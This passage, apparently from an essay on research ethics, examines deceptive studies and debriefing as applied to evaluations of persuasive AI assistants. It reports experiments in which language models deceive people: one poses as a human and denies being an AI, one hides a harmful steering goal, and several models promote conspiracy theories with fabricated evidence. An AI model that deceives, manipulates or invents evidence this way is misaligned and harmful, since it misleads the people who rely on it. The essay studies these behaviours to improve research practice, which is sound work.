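The overall difference in return rates was not statistically significant, but the sample was so small that the study could have missed a drop of nearly 20 percentage points. The drop among women was the only difference in return rates that remained significant after Jamison and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. People who had been both deceived and unlucky with their earnings also seemed less likely to come back, perhaps because they wondered whether the bad luck was rigged too.

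The deceived participants who returned played much as the others did, except in the gambles, where more of them switched back and forth in a way that made no sense. Jamison and colleagues suggest that these people may no longer have taken the research seriously, but the percentages correspond to about nine deceived participants and two others. The researchers concluded that the results gave "qualified support" to the economists' ban.

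Later tests have mostly not supported the economists' view. Rahwan and colleagues report that a replication of the Berkeley study lost only 8 percent of its participants between rounds and found no differences in behavior. In *Much Ado About Deception*, Barrera and Simpson (2012) tested direct exposure to deception in one experiment and indirect exposure in another, and found no significant effect on the validity of the results in either.

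Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) compared more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online participant pools, without deceiving any of them. According to the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive*, people who had been deceived before were no more likely to be suspicious. When asked directly, people in the psychology pools expressed the most suspicion and people in the online pools the least, even though online pools usually allow deception. Suspicious participants behaved like trusting ones in games about dividing money, and a statistical analysis favored "no effect" over "some effect" by more than 30 to 1.

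Suspicious participants don't always admit their suspicions, which weakens such comparisons. In an experiment by Taylor and Shepperd (1996), participants compared the feedback they had received and worked out that it was false, yet none of them told the interviewer. If some of the people whom Krasnow and colleagues counted as trusting hid their doubts, the comparison would understate any difference between trusting and suspicious people.

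Suspicion does matter in some kinds of research. Hertwig and Ortmann found 14 studies of conformity that compared suspicious and unsuspicious participants. The suspicious participants conformed less in ten of these studies and more in none. This makes sense because a person who thinks the other "participants" are actors has no reason to defer to them, whereas a person dividing $20 may not care much who the other person is. They also found that earlier deception may affect people more when the new study resembles the old one.

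### The participant pool for AI studies

Persuasion and reliance evaluations are more like the conformity studies than the money games, because they measure how far people go along with someone else. The evaluations also resemble one another. A person on a recruitment platform might chat with a savings assistant in March, learn that it had a hidden sales goal, and then chat with a health assistant in another evaluation in April.

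Participants' suspicion probably makes models look safer than they are. Suppose that the savings assistant would move unsuspecting people $5 toward the fund, that a fifth of participants now suspect a hidden goal, and that suspicion halves the effect, as warnings did in some political experiments. The developer would measure an average effect of $4.50. The error is small for one study, but it would grow as more people in the pool learned what such studies are usually about. A developer comparing this year's model with last year's could then mistake a drop in the measured effect for an improvement in the model.

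Reliance research has a similar problem with claims about accuracy. Collins cites an experiment in which Rastogi and colleagues (2022) told participants that an AI model was 85 percent accurate. They chose the training examples to fit that figure, but the model was 66.5 percent accurate on the test data. In another experiment, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested food advice from a nonexistent "AI" so that they could control its errors. Participants who discover such deception may stop believing what researchers say about an AI's accuracy. If they then ignore advice from a system that really is 85 percent accurate, the next researcher will record their caution as under-reliance.

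No one seems to have shown that this is already happening on a large scale. Past deception made no difference in the honesty experiments by Rahwan and colleagues, but reporting a die roll doesn't require believing anyone's advice. A more useful experiment would give an honest chatbot study to people who had recently been in a deceptive one and compare them with people who hadn't.

The economists' concern also gives researchers a reason never to tell participants they were deceived, since in Epley and Huff's experiment the people who learned of the deception were the ones who became suspicious. Staying silent would protect other researchers by keeping the pool trusting, but it would leave participants deceived. Separate pools are a better solution. The Berkeley laboratory kept one list of people for honest studies only and moved anyone a researcher had deceived to another list.

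### Trust that people still need afterwards

A participant can avoid psychologists for the rest of her life without much harm, but avoiding doctors is harder. In *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, Dowrick, Hughes and colleagues (2007) explored how deception might affect the relationship between patients and doctors. They interviewed 14 family doctors, eight psychiatrists and five patients with experience of depression in Liverpool, individually or in groups, about a trial that had not yet taken place.

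The trial would have separated the effect of an antidepressant from the effect of believing that you are taking one. Researchers would have told half of the patients that they were getting the drug and the other half that they were getting a placebo. In each group, this would have been true for half of the patients and false for the rest. The interviewees mostly understood the scientific reason for the deception. They also accepted white lies in ordinary life, and only one, a psychiatrist, thought that deception was always wrong in research.

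Even so, the great majority rejected a version in which patients would learn of the deception only at the end. Only three of the 27 said they would take part in it or recruit for it. They worried about patients' safety and about whether severely depressed people could give valid consent, and many considered trust critical. One doctor said he or she could not lie to patients about a trial and then expect them to believe what they heard about their mother or their children. A psychiatrist worried that approving one deceptive trial would set a precedent for riskier ones.

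Doctors and patients disagreed about who would be to blame. Many of the doctors preferred not to know which patients were being misled, so that they could stay honest with their patients. Patients tended to want their doctor to know, and one said that the doctor "should know" and should tell patients because they trust their doctor. If a bank lets an outside laboratory test a deceptive assistant on its customers, they might likewise expect the bank to know and to tell them, because they trust it.

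The interviews can't establish how much trust a real trial would destroy, because Dowrick and colleagues asked about a hypothetical case. People who are indignant about an imagined lie may be calmer about an actual one. The answers were also not always consistent. One patient said that no greater good could justify undermining trust so seriously, but also that he or she would probably join any of the proposed trials while still depressed. Willingness to take part may sometimes reflect how badly a person wants help rather than whether that person finds the deception acceptable.

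The interviews suggest that the harm of deception in an AI evaluation depends partly on whether people have to keep relying on the assistant that misled them. A saver who learns that the assistant in her own banking app misled her still has to decide whether to believe what it tells her about her mortgage, whereas she can simply stop using an assistant invented for a study.

### Long conversations and attachment

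Even in 2025 and 2026, researchers have rarely measured the harm from deceptive AI studies directly. They routinely measure how much a chatbot changed people's beliefs, but much less often how people felt a month after learning they had been deceived.

One of the closest cases comes from research on romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks building an emotional bond with a victim before asking for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Participants thought both partners were human, but one was a language model that made small typing mistakes, went offline at night, got back in touch after long silences and denied being an AI. Participants had agreed beforehand that the researchers could withhold some elements of the study.

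These participants trusted the model more than the human partner and sent it most of their messages. One called its companionship "almost addictive." Another briefly suspected that it was an AI but believed its story about typing between work projects. After learning the truth, this participant said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

When participants in the older experiments learned the truth, they usually had to give up only a false belief about a task or a test score, but this participant lost a friend. People also confide in someone who listens well, and they can't take back what they said when they learn that the listener was a program. The researchers had told participants that they would log and analyze the messages, so the privacy risk was not hidden, but a person may tell a lonely software developer things that she would not tell a program.

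Gressel and colleagues took more care than most. They screened people for risk of distress, scanned messages for signs of anxiety or self-harm, had an assistant review conversations twice a day, and arranged for phone calls and counseling if needed. They also limited the study to a week because of the risks of attachment and deception. No distress events occurred.

That result is weaker than it sounds. With 22 participants, finding no cases is compatible with a true rate as high as about 13 percent. The monitoring also covered the week of conversation, when participants were enjoying talking to a friend they believed was real. Any grief or embarrassment about the deception would begin when it was revealed, after most of the messages the system could scan. Once participants knew that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 could tell which, and people who suddenly see the signs may blame themselves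 for having missed them.

### Changed trust in AI

A deceptive AI study can also change how people feel about chatbots in general. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them toward something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. About half saw live warnings about its tactics and hidden aims, and they rated the chatbot less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned than the others did.

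The participants were right to trust that chatbot less, so their loss of trust in it did not harm them. Losing trust in a trustworthy assistant would be harmful, for example if someone stopped using one that helps her manage a chronic illness. More than half of the participants used AI daily or almost daily, so a general loss of trust in AI could affect much more of their lives than resentment toward psychologists would. But someone who used to accept whatever a chatbot told her may be better off trusting chatbots less. Researchers can't tell from a drop in average trust whether participants were harmed or helped. They would have to check whether participants had become better at telling good advice from bad.

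Smith and colleagues did ask about AI assistants in general, both before the conversation and after revealing the hidden aim. They asked whether assistants give competent advice, care about users' interests and are honest about what they are trying to do, and whether participants would act on the advice without checking it. These are sensible questions that other evaluators could copy. But every participant met the manipulative chatbot and learned its aim before answering the second time, so any change in their answers could come from the deception, the bad advice or discovering what chatbots can do.

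The developer of the savings assistant could separate these effects fairly cheaply. It could tell a randomly chosen group about the sales goal beforehand and the rest only afterwards, then contact everyone a month later. If 300 deceived participants replied and none reported lasting distress, the true rate among similar people would probably be below 1 percent. The developer could also count how many people in each group signed up for another study, as Jamison and colleagues did, because people who are too polite to say they minded may still choose not to return.

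## Does debriefing undo what participants were led to believe?

Researchers who deceive participants usually plan to undo the effects afterward. Milgram relied on this in his reply to Baumrind. *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (Miketta, 2018) identifies that reply as the first published use of the word "debriefing" in psychology. The British military had coined the word for questioning pilots after missions. Psychologists adopted debriefing long before anyone had good evidence that it worked. In 1977, Frederick Tesch mocked his colleagues for assuming that the effects of an experiment "conveniently cease when the participants leave our experiments."

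### Four jobs

Suppose the savings assistant falsely told participants that the technology fund had never had a losing year. In the debriefing, the developer has to disclose the deception, correct the false belief about the fund, repair any distress, and let people withdraw their data. Doing one of these well does not guarantee the others. A participant can understand that the assistant misled her and still think that technology funds hardly ever lose money. She can also have accurate beliefs about both the assistant and the fund and still feel foolish.

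Letting participants withdraw their data is the simplest part of debriefing. A debriefing template from Erasmus University Rotterdam (2023) tells participants that they can have their data permanently deleted and will be paid either way. The recruitment platform Prolific also states in its rules, *Can I run studies that deceive participants?*, that participants should be able to withdraw consent after the debriefing. A few people withdraw even when the deception is trivial, as 14 of 837 did in two experiments about a video of a theft (discussed below).

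If the developer has already trained its next model on the transcripts, however, deleting them will not remove whatever the model learned.

### Why retracted beliefs survive

Belief perseverance is people's tendency to keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) is a classic demonstration. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told them they had done well or badly, then revealed that this feedback had been chosen at random in advance. Participants who were told they did badly still rated their ability lower than those told they did well. In the second experiment, observers who watched both the feedback and the retraction also kept their false impressions.

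A common explanation is that people look for reasons why a piece of news might be true. A student who hears that she is bad at judging suicide notes may remember that she often misreads her friends' moods. After the researchers retract the score, she still has this memory, which may be accurate, as a reason to think she is bad at the task.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave people two case studies suggesting that risk-takers make good firefighters, or bad ones, and asked some of them to write down why this might be so. Participants' belief in these theories persisted after they learned that the researchers had made up the cases. In a later experiment that Miketta describes, people who had come up with their own explanations kept believing a discredited result more than people who had only read someone else's.

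This is a bad sign for chatbot studies, because a conversation gives people many chances to produce reasons. The savings assistant might ask a participant what she is saving for. She says her children's education, in fifteen years, and the assistant replies that such a long horizon suits the fund. The developer can later retract the claim about losing years, but her own fairly reasonable argument about the fifteen years remains.

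Ross and colleagues also tried a "process" debriefing, in which they discussed perseverance itself with participants, and found that this was generally enough to remove the mistaken self-perceptions. The experiment did not show what participants were thinking, but a plausible explanation is that a student who is told only that her score was fake must work out which of her other thoughts depended on it, and she may never try. If she also knows how perseverance works, she can recognize the memory about her friends as something she recalled to explain the score, and give it less weight.

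According to Miketta, McFarland and colleagues (2007) debriefed participants even more effectively by also telling them that the test measured nothing. Someone who learns only that her score was fake may wonder what her real score was and guess something close to the fake one, but if she also learns that the test was worthless, she has no real score to wonder about. The developer could similarly tell participants that it invented the fund, and that the assistant therefore knew nothing about any fund's history.

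Participants also have no strong reason to believe a debriefing from a researcher who has just admitted to lying to them. A link to an independent record of how technology funds have performed would probably persuade a participant more than another assurance from the developer.

### When people still feel bad

Miketta and Friese (2019), in *Debriefed but still troubled?*, tested McFarland's method on feedback that matters more to people than feedback about their skill with suicide notes. In five experiments, German students heard that they had done badly on a supposed intelligence test, or that two other participants did not find them particularly intelligent, likable or attractive. The researchers debriefed some students before measuring the effects of the feedback and others afterwards.

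Miketta's thesis, which contains an earlier manuscript of the article, pools the results. Without a debriefing, the bad feedback left students' mood, self-esteem and view of themselves 0.65 standard deviations below those of the comparison groups. After a written debriefing, the gap was still 0.55. Among students who had received bad feedback, those who were debriefed scored only 0.22 standard deviations better than those who were not. Neither debriefing students in person nor having them write a self-affirming essay after the written debriefing fully reversed the effect.

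The individual experiments were too small to support firm conclusions about recovery. In the last one, average self-esteem was 3.93 on a five-point scale without the bad feedback, 3.44 with it, and 3.83 with the feedback and a written debriefing. That looks like a nearly complete recovery, but with 123 students split into five groups, it could easily be chance. The pooled figures are more reliable, but they may exaggerate the damage, because the comparison group in the likability experiments had just been told they were attractive, and part of the gap comes from their pleasure at hearing it.

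Up to two days later, the students who had received bad feedback still felt a full standard deviation worse about the experience than the others. But the questions were about the study, the feedback and the experimenter, and a student may fully understand the debriefing and still resent having been insulted for no good reason. The follow-up is therefore good evidence of lasting resentment but weaker evidence of lasting damage to self-esteem.

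Feelings may outlast corrections even when nobody has been insulted. Miketta describes experiments in which Sherman and Kim (2002) told people that certain Chinese characters had pleasant or unpleasant meanings, and later told them the real, neutral ones. Participants could remember the real meanings but still preferred the characters first paired with something pleasant. A saver might likewise pass a quiz on the fund's true record and still feel warmly about technology funds.

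### Vague and specific corrections

Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, ran the two experiments with the video of a theft. In the second, they misled some students with later questions that described a woman's gray jacket as red and a stolen wallet as a camera. Some students then got no debriefing. Others got a typical one, which disclosed that the study had contained misinformation and explained why. The rest got an enhanced version, which also explained how memory errors happen and identified the camera, but not the red jacket, as false. About eight days later, the researchers tested everyone again.

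| False detail | Still accepted it after no debriefing | After a typical debriefing | After an enhanced debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen camera | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Red jacket | 77% | 78% | 74% |

The percentages cover only the misled students who had initially accepted the detail. The typical debriefing was hardly better than none. Students who received it knew about the deception and rated their understanding of what the researchers had been trying to find out at 4.4 out of 5, but they went on making the mistake.

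The process debriefing's explanation of how memory errors arise did not help with the error about the jacket, which nobody had pointed out. In the suicide-note experiments, participants had received only one piece of false feedback, so they knew which belief the explanation applied to. Greenspan and Loftus did not test a typical debriefing that named the camera, so naming the error might be enough without the explanation.

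Corrections may also change what people believe without changing what they remember. Greenspan and Loftus describe a study in which researchers falsely suggested to people that they had gone up in a hot air balloon as children. After the debriefing, more than half of those who had formed a false memory gave it up, and another 38 percent stopped believing it but still had some memory of it. One participant accepted that the ride had never happened, but said, "I really still have images of the balloon." Keeping such images seems fairly harmless as long as the person remembers that they are false.

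Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* that standard debriefings corrected political misinformation less well than harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. Misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Among people who received a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than among people who had seen no misinformation.

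Clayton and colleagues then designed a debriefing that gave participants a detailed fact-check immediately after measuring the effects and had them click a button to affirm that they had seen false information. In two experiments with 4,772 people in total, the new debriefing made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no detectable effect.

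The button makes this result harder to interpret. A person who has just clicked "I affirm" next to a statement that there is no evidence for a claim knows which answer is expected when asked about it a moment later. Clayton and colleagues leave open whether the change in people's beliefs was sincere or lasting.

Two Irish studies provide better evidence about lasting effects. In *Fool Me Twice* (Murphy, Loftus and colleagues, 2020), voters read invented news stories a week before the 2018 abortion referendum. One story said that a campaign had to destroy illegal posters. The researchers then debriefed the voters by showing them the stories again, marked "FALSE". Six months later, 14 percent of returning participants falsely remembered the poster story, compared with 24 percent before the debriefing and 21 percent of people who had not been in the earlier study. Returning participants were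 also less likely than these newcomers to "remember" a new fake story (9 percent compared with 16 percent).

They were also less likely to remember a true story about Pope Francis (15 percent versus 25 percent), so general suspicion may explain some of the improvement. Surprisingly, learning that the poster story was false did not make people wary of the same story about the other side. Those who had first read it about their own side, and now read it about their opponents, falsely remembered it 23 percent of the time, about as often as newcomers did.

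Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, contacted people a week after showing them invented stories about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. False memories and beliefs had declined, and small effects on their plans, such as whether to download a contact-tracing app, had disappeared. Because the researchers did not want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic, they had no undebriefed comparison group, so some of the decline may have been ordinary forgetting. They analyzed follow-up answers from only 1,547 of the 4,228 people who had completed the original study, and those who had left annoyed or unconvinced were probably less likely to return.

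These results are reasonably consistent. A general admission that a study contained false information does little, but a correction that names the false claim usually works, at least for that claim. Greene and Murphy note that fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers reported giving a specific debriefing. In a chatbot study, researchers also can't list the false claims in advance, because the model generates different ones in every conversation.

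### Debriefing by chatbot

Corrective debriefing discloses the deception and also rebuts the specific false claims a participant heard. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a second AI read the transcript of each conversation and rebut the false claims in it.

Across four studies, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it. The consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate, and the researchers did not hide that participants were talking to an AI. In the first study, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed and allowed it to invent evidence. After conversations that typically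 lasted about five minutes, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

Everyone who had talked to the AI promoting a theory was then debriefed in two stages. First, they read that the AI may have used false or fabricated information, and had to affirm that they understood they had probably seen false claims. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which was given the full transcript and the first AI's instructions and told to rebut each false claim. Afterwards, they rated the theory a third time. The researchers repeated the experiment with the standard version of GPT-4o, which promoted the theories just as readily.

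| Average change in belief, out of 100 | First study (safeguards removed) | Second study (standard GPT-4o) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the AI promoted the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the debriefing | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| From the start to the end | −5.81 | −3.20 |

The columns don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the first row for people's initial ratings. One participant in the second study started out 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behavior. Their confidence rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 percent after the debriefing.

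In the third study, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate information, and belief rose by just 4.55 points. In the fourth, they used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories or refused to promote them, and belief fell. GPT-4o, though older and weaker than these models, again delivered corrections that reversed the increases.

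This is the best evidence so far that researchers can reverse AI persuasion, but the participants gave their final ratings immediately after the correction. Greenspan and Loftus waited a week, and Murphy and colleagues waited six months. The delay matters because people may remember a claim longer than they remember its retraction, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. A participant might leave convinced that the evidence about the planes was fake, but a month later remember the evidence and forget that it was fake.

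Demand effects may also have contributed, since participants had just affirmed that the AI had probably misled them. These effects are usually smaller than 0.20 standard deviations online, or about 2.3 points in the first conspiracy study, which is far too small to explain a fall of 19.2 points. But they could account for much of the final difference of 3.20 or 5.81 points below the starting level, especially since the cue in the debriefing was stronger than those in most demand experiments.

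### Repair or more persuasion?

Participants ended up believing the conspiracy theories less than when they arrived. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories as false and only 2 percent as true, so most participants who became more skeptical were probably better informed than before.

Even so, repairing an experiment's effects should mean returning people to where they would have been without it. The corrective conversation was very similar to the conversations in which other participants heard arguments against their theory, and those lowered belief by about 12 points. People who had heard the theory promoted were therefore persuaded twice, in opposite directions, and the researchers treated the second persuasion as the remedy. Baumrind would probably consider this a milder form of inflicted insight.

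Participants may also have overcorrected. In the first study, only 26.5 percent of the checkable claims supporting the theories were clearly false. Someone who hears that the AI made things up might also discard its accurate points. Learning that an AI lied on instruction gives her a reason to ignore what it said, but no new reason to think the theory is false. She should end up believing the theory less than she did at the start only if the second AI gave her new evidence against it. Two percent of the theories were true, which amounts to about eleven people in the first study's promotion group. Those participants would have become less accurate if they ended up believing the theory less than they did at the start.

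In the fourth study, the researchers also debriefed people after the AI had argued against their theory, sometimes with invented evidence, and their belief in it stayed low. So participants did not simply dismiss everything the first AI had said. Perhaps they could tell the good arguments from the bad ones, or perhaps GPT-4o leaned against conspiracy theories whichever side it was correcting.

A debriefing that leaves belief in the theory lower than it was before the study is therefore best described as further influence. This is easy to defend when the theory is false, but would be much harder to defend on a question of policy or values. If a chatbot raised support for a universal basic income by 12 points and the debriefing left it 4 points below its original level, the researchers would have reduced support for the policy. On such questions, they should correct factual errors and avoid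 arguing for the other side. In the savings study, the developer should say what is false about the fund's record, but not use a second assistant to talk people out of investing.

### Who and what a debriefing misses

Participants can close the browser at any time, and people who are upset or angry seem especially likely to do so. In the conspiracy studies, people dropped out at similar rates whether the AI was promoting a theory or arguing against it. Similar dropout rates protect the comparison between the groups, but anyone who left after hearing fabricated evidence and before the debriefing did not hear the correction.

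Prolific requires researchers to debrief people who withdraw or run out of time. It suggests showing the debriefing on screen immediately after the deceptive part or including it in a follow-up message. Researchers who debrief participants immediately cannot measure whether the deception has lasting effects. A developer that wants to know whether savers still favor the fund a month later has to leave them misinformed until then. Some may invest in the meantime, and others may stop replying.

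Many people who stay to the end will click through a page of text without reading it. Greenspan and Loftus split their debriefing into short pages and made students spend several seconds on each. Google DeepMind quizzed participants in its manipulation studies, and Costello and colleagues made people talk about the false claims, which is harder to do without paying attention. Passing a quiz shows that a participant understood the correction, but, as with the Chinese characters, knowing the right answer may not change her preference.

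Persuasion can also spread to beliefs that nobody corrects. In the first conspiracy study, the AI that promoted one theory also increased belief in theories it had not discussed, and raised trust in AI by half a point on a seven-point scale. After the debriefing, the researchers measured belief in the original theory again, but not belief in the other theories or trust in AI. Participants may have lost their extra trust when they learned that the AI had lied, or the second AI's helpfulness may have reinforced it.

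A list of false claims also leaves out true statements that mislead. Even in the quarter of the first study's conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion raised belief by 10.7 points. If the savings assistant truthfully cites the fund's three good years but omits the heavy loss just before them, a fact-checker will find nothing to rebut, so the developer has to tell participants about the loss.

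Participants may also have passed the claim on to others. In the Erasmus template, researchers ask participants not to discuss the study with anyone who might take part later, which is a reasonable way to protect the experiment. But a saver who has already recommended technology funds to her brother ought to tell him that the claim was false, and researchers should encourage her to do so during the debriefing.

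In a covert field experiment, the researchers may not know whom they influenced. A bank can message every customer who used a test version of its app, but researchers who post AI-written arguments on a public forum can write to the people who replied and not to those who only read the arguments.

### How to show that a debriefing worked

The developer could check each of the four jobs separately.

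| Job | What to measure | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosing the deception | Whether participants can say what the assistant's instructions were | They still describe a usability test |
| Correcting beliefs | Belief in each false claim and in related ones, trust in AI, and how people split a new bonus, both at once and a month later | They differ from people who never talked to the assistant |
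| Repairing distress | Mood and confidence about money, with someone outside the research team asking the questions | They feel worse than people who never talked to the assistant |
| Withdrawing data | How many people ask for deletion, and how many knew that they could | People objected but did not know how to withdraw |

Comparing participants with people who never talked to the assistant is better than comparing them with their own initial views, because views about technology funds may change in a month for other reasons. The developer can test the debriefing without leaving anyone permanently deceived. It can measure some participants' beliefs just before debriefing them and others' just after, as Clayton and colleagues did, and then compare different debriefings over the following month.

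It should also include individual results, not just the average. If four-fifths of participants ended 10 points below their starting belief and the rest ended 11 points above it, a fifth of the participants would still be misled, but the average would be 5.8 points below the start, almost exactly the result of the first conspiracy study.

Finding no significant difference between the groups is not enough either, because a small study can easily miss one. The developer should decide in advance how much leftover influence it would accept, say $1 of the $20 bonus. If people's splits have a standard deviation of $5, 300 people in each group would give a margin of error of about 80 cents. If the groups then differed by 10 cents, the developer could rule out a leftover influence of more than about 90 cents.

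The developer should include everyone who started the conversation in its final count. Suppose 1,000 savers heard the false claim, 80 left before the debriefing, and 5 percent of the other 920 still believed the claim a month later. The developer would know of 46 people still misinformed, but the true number could be as high as 126 if all 80 who left also still believed it.

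## What can replace unannounced deception?

Participants can agree to a deception without knowing what it will be, as people do when they buy tickets to a magic show. The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller have proposed "authorized deception," in which researchers tell people before they join that something about the study will mislead them, but not what. Researchers can also ask someone else for permission, use invented topics or test a chatbot on simulated users, but most of these alternatives limit what an evaluation can measure.

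### How authorized deception works

Miller and colleagues wanted a method for studies like the proposed antidepressant trial, in which researchers would lie to half of the patients about whether they were taking a drug. In their model consent form, the investigators admit that they "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study" and explain that valid results require this. They promise to reveal the misdescribed parts at the end, and state that an independent ethics committee has found the form accurate about the major risks and benefits.

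The participant learns that the researchers will mislead her on purpose, that they will admit it afterwards, and that the lie does not conceal a major risk, but she doesn't learn which part of the description is false. She can't check the claim about risk without reading the real plan, so she has to trust the ethics board, which reads it for her. The board has to decide whether the study needs the deception, whether the results justify it, and whether the hidden part contains a risk that belongs on the consent form. Miller and colleagues want a committee with no vested interest in the research, so a developer's own staff could hardly assure participants that the deception about the savings assistant hides no major risk.

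Wendler and Miller set a further condition, which Um quotes: researchers should not deceive people about anything that would "affect their willingness to participate." A false description of a skin cream probably meets this condition, but a hidden sales pitch does not, because the saver who once lost her money to a persuasive adviser would refuse to take part if she knew about it. By this standard, the developer can't just tell participants that it has misdescribed some aspects of the study. It has to disclose at least that the assistant may try to influence them.

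The wording of the warning matters too. Miller and colleagues discuss a study of the stimulant dexamfetamine, in which researchers warned participants that some information "may be inaccurate." This was an understatement at best, because the researchers had planned to lie to two of the four groups, and "inaccurate" suggests a mistake rather than a lie.

It also matters who does the deceiving. In a pain experiment on 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome, researchers described placebos as proven drugs, and the women's regular gastroenterologist performed the study. Miller and colleagues think even authorized deception is hard to defend in such a case, especially since another clinician could have performed the study. A bank that tests a misleading assistant on its own customers is in a similar position and would do better to recruit people who aren't its customers.

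### Does a warning change the results?

The main worry is that people who know about a trick will look for it. Three experiments found no sign of this, and Miller and colleagues describe two of them. In 1974, Holmes and Bennett told psychology students to expect between two and eight painful electric shocks after a red light came on, but gave them none. Some of the students had heard beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception, but their pulse, breathing and reported anxiety were no different from the others'. This was a weak test, because those students were told only about deception in general and were not warned that this experiment might involve it.

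Wiener and Erker (1986) came closer to authorized deception. They gave 68 psychology students a summary of a real rape trial and told half of them the wrong verdict. Half of the students had read in the consent form that "you may be purposefully misinformed." The warning made no detectable difference to how students assigned responsibility for the crime.

In *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, Martin and Katz (2010) warned some participants using the model wording, which an experimenter also repeated aloud. They told all 40 adults in the study that they were testing a painkilling cream called Alevocaine, which was actually a moisturizer, and applied heat to their forearms. To make the cream seem to work, they secretly turned down the heat on the skin it covered. Then they tested that skin and a comparison patch at the same temperature. On a scale from 0 to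 10, warned participants rated the pain 1.05 points lower under the cream, compared with 1.40 points lower for unwarned participants. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57).

The gap could also be real. With 20 people in each group, its margin of error was about 1.2 points. A warning that halved the placebo effect would have lowered it by 0.7 points, which an experiment of this size would usually miss. Wiener and Erker had only about 17 students for each combination of warning and verdict, and psychology students often expect deception anyway.

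In much larger experiments by Orchinik and Rand, a warning about AI persuasion roughly halved a chatbot's effect, which is evidence on the other side.

The results differ partly because of sample size, but probably also because the warnings differed in content. Martin and Katz's participants knew that something was false but not what, and the cream had just seemed to relieve their pain. Orchinik and Rand gave people a reason to doubt what the study was about to measure, and those people had only the chatbot's claims to judge by. A consent form admitting that the researchers have misdescribed "certain aspects" of a savings study might therefore reduce persuasion less than a warning about the assistant, but it would also give people less information for deciding whether to take part.

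No one seems to have tested the model wording in a persuasion study with a chatbot. The developer could test it by randomly giving savers that notice, a specific warning about the assistant, or neither. If savers' final splits have a standard deviation of $5, a test with about 400 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting a $1 difference. The group given neither would still be deceived without warning, so the developer should publish the results so that others don't have to repeat the test.

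A general notice can also make people suspect the wrong thing. A saver who knows that something in the study is untrue might decide that the $20 is fake and risk all of it on the fund. The developer can prevent this by telling participants which parts of the study are true, starting with the fact that the $20 is real.

### Anxiety, refusals and vague agreement

A notice about deception might make people anxious, particularly if they are about to try an unfamiliar drug. Martin and Katz had participants complete a 65-item mood questionnaire after the consent form and again after the debriefing. They found no significant difference in mood between the warned and unwarned groups, and both groups were less tense and less angry at the end. Most of the warned participants preferred knowing about the deception in advance. The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects, and people who volunteer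 for heat pain may be calmer than most, although a chat about a $20 bonus is also much less alarming than heat pain or an unfamiliar drug.

The warnings in Orchinik and Rand's experiments lowered people's general trust in generative AI by only an estimated 0.83 points out of 100, which is not statistically significant.

Some people will refuse to join a study if they know it involves deception. But Miller and colleagues cite a clinical study by Boter and colleagues (2004), in which the researchers told patients that some details of its purpose were being withheld and found no substantial effect on enrollment. Miller and colleagues argue that if a notice drives people away, those people did not want to be deceived, which counts against deceiving them without telling them.

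In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9 percent of people assigned to receive no warning failed to finish, compared with 10.3 percent of those assigned to the general warning and 11.6 percent of those assigned to also learn which way the chatbot would argue. These differences may be due to chance. If they are real, about four people in a hundred would rather leave than talk to a chatbot that they know is trying to change their mind, and an unannounced study would have deceived them against their will.

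If some people leave after reading the notice, the results describe only those willing to face a persuasive chatbot. The study will overestimate the assistant's influence on customers in general if the people who leave are unusually wary, and underestimate it if they are people who know they are easily persuaded. The developer can at least count how many leave.

Um also objects that a blanket warning is too vague to count as permission. This objection is harder to answer, but researchers can choose how much to reveal. They can tell participants that something in the study is untrue, that the assistant may have a goal it will not mention, or that it will promote the technology fund. The second option is usually the best, because it lets the woman who lost her savings decline to take part without telling everyone else which investment to distrust.

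### What participants in AI studies agreed to

Researchers who study persuasive or misleading AI have mostly used weaker notices than the one for the skin cream. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) did not warn participants about deception. Their notice mentioned only questions about people's "attitudes towards information and AI systems." They had 1,192 people judge 20 news headlines or trivia statements, read an AI's verdict on each and revise their answers. About half of the AI's feedback was deceptive.

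| Study | What researchers told people beforehand | What they held back | Did participants authorize the deception? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Martin and Katz | That they had intentionally misdescribed parts of the study | The painkiller was a moisturizer | Yes, without knowing what kind it was |
| Costello and colleagues | That information in the study might not be accurate | In most of the studies, the AI had permission to invent evidence | Almost |
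| Velez and colleagues | That they might encounter persuasive information | For one group, the chatbot had instructions to argue against their views | No, the notice was only a hint |
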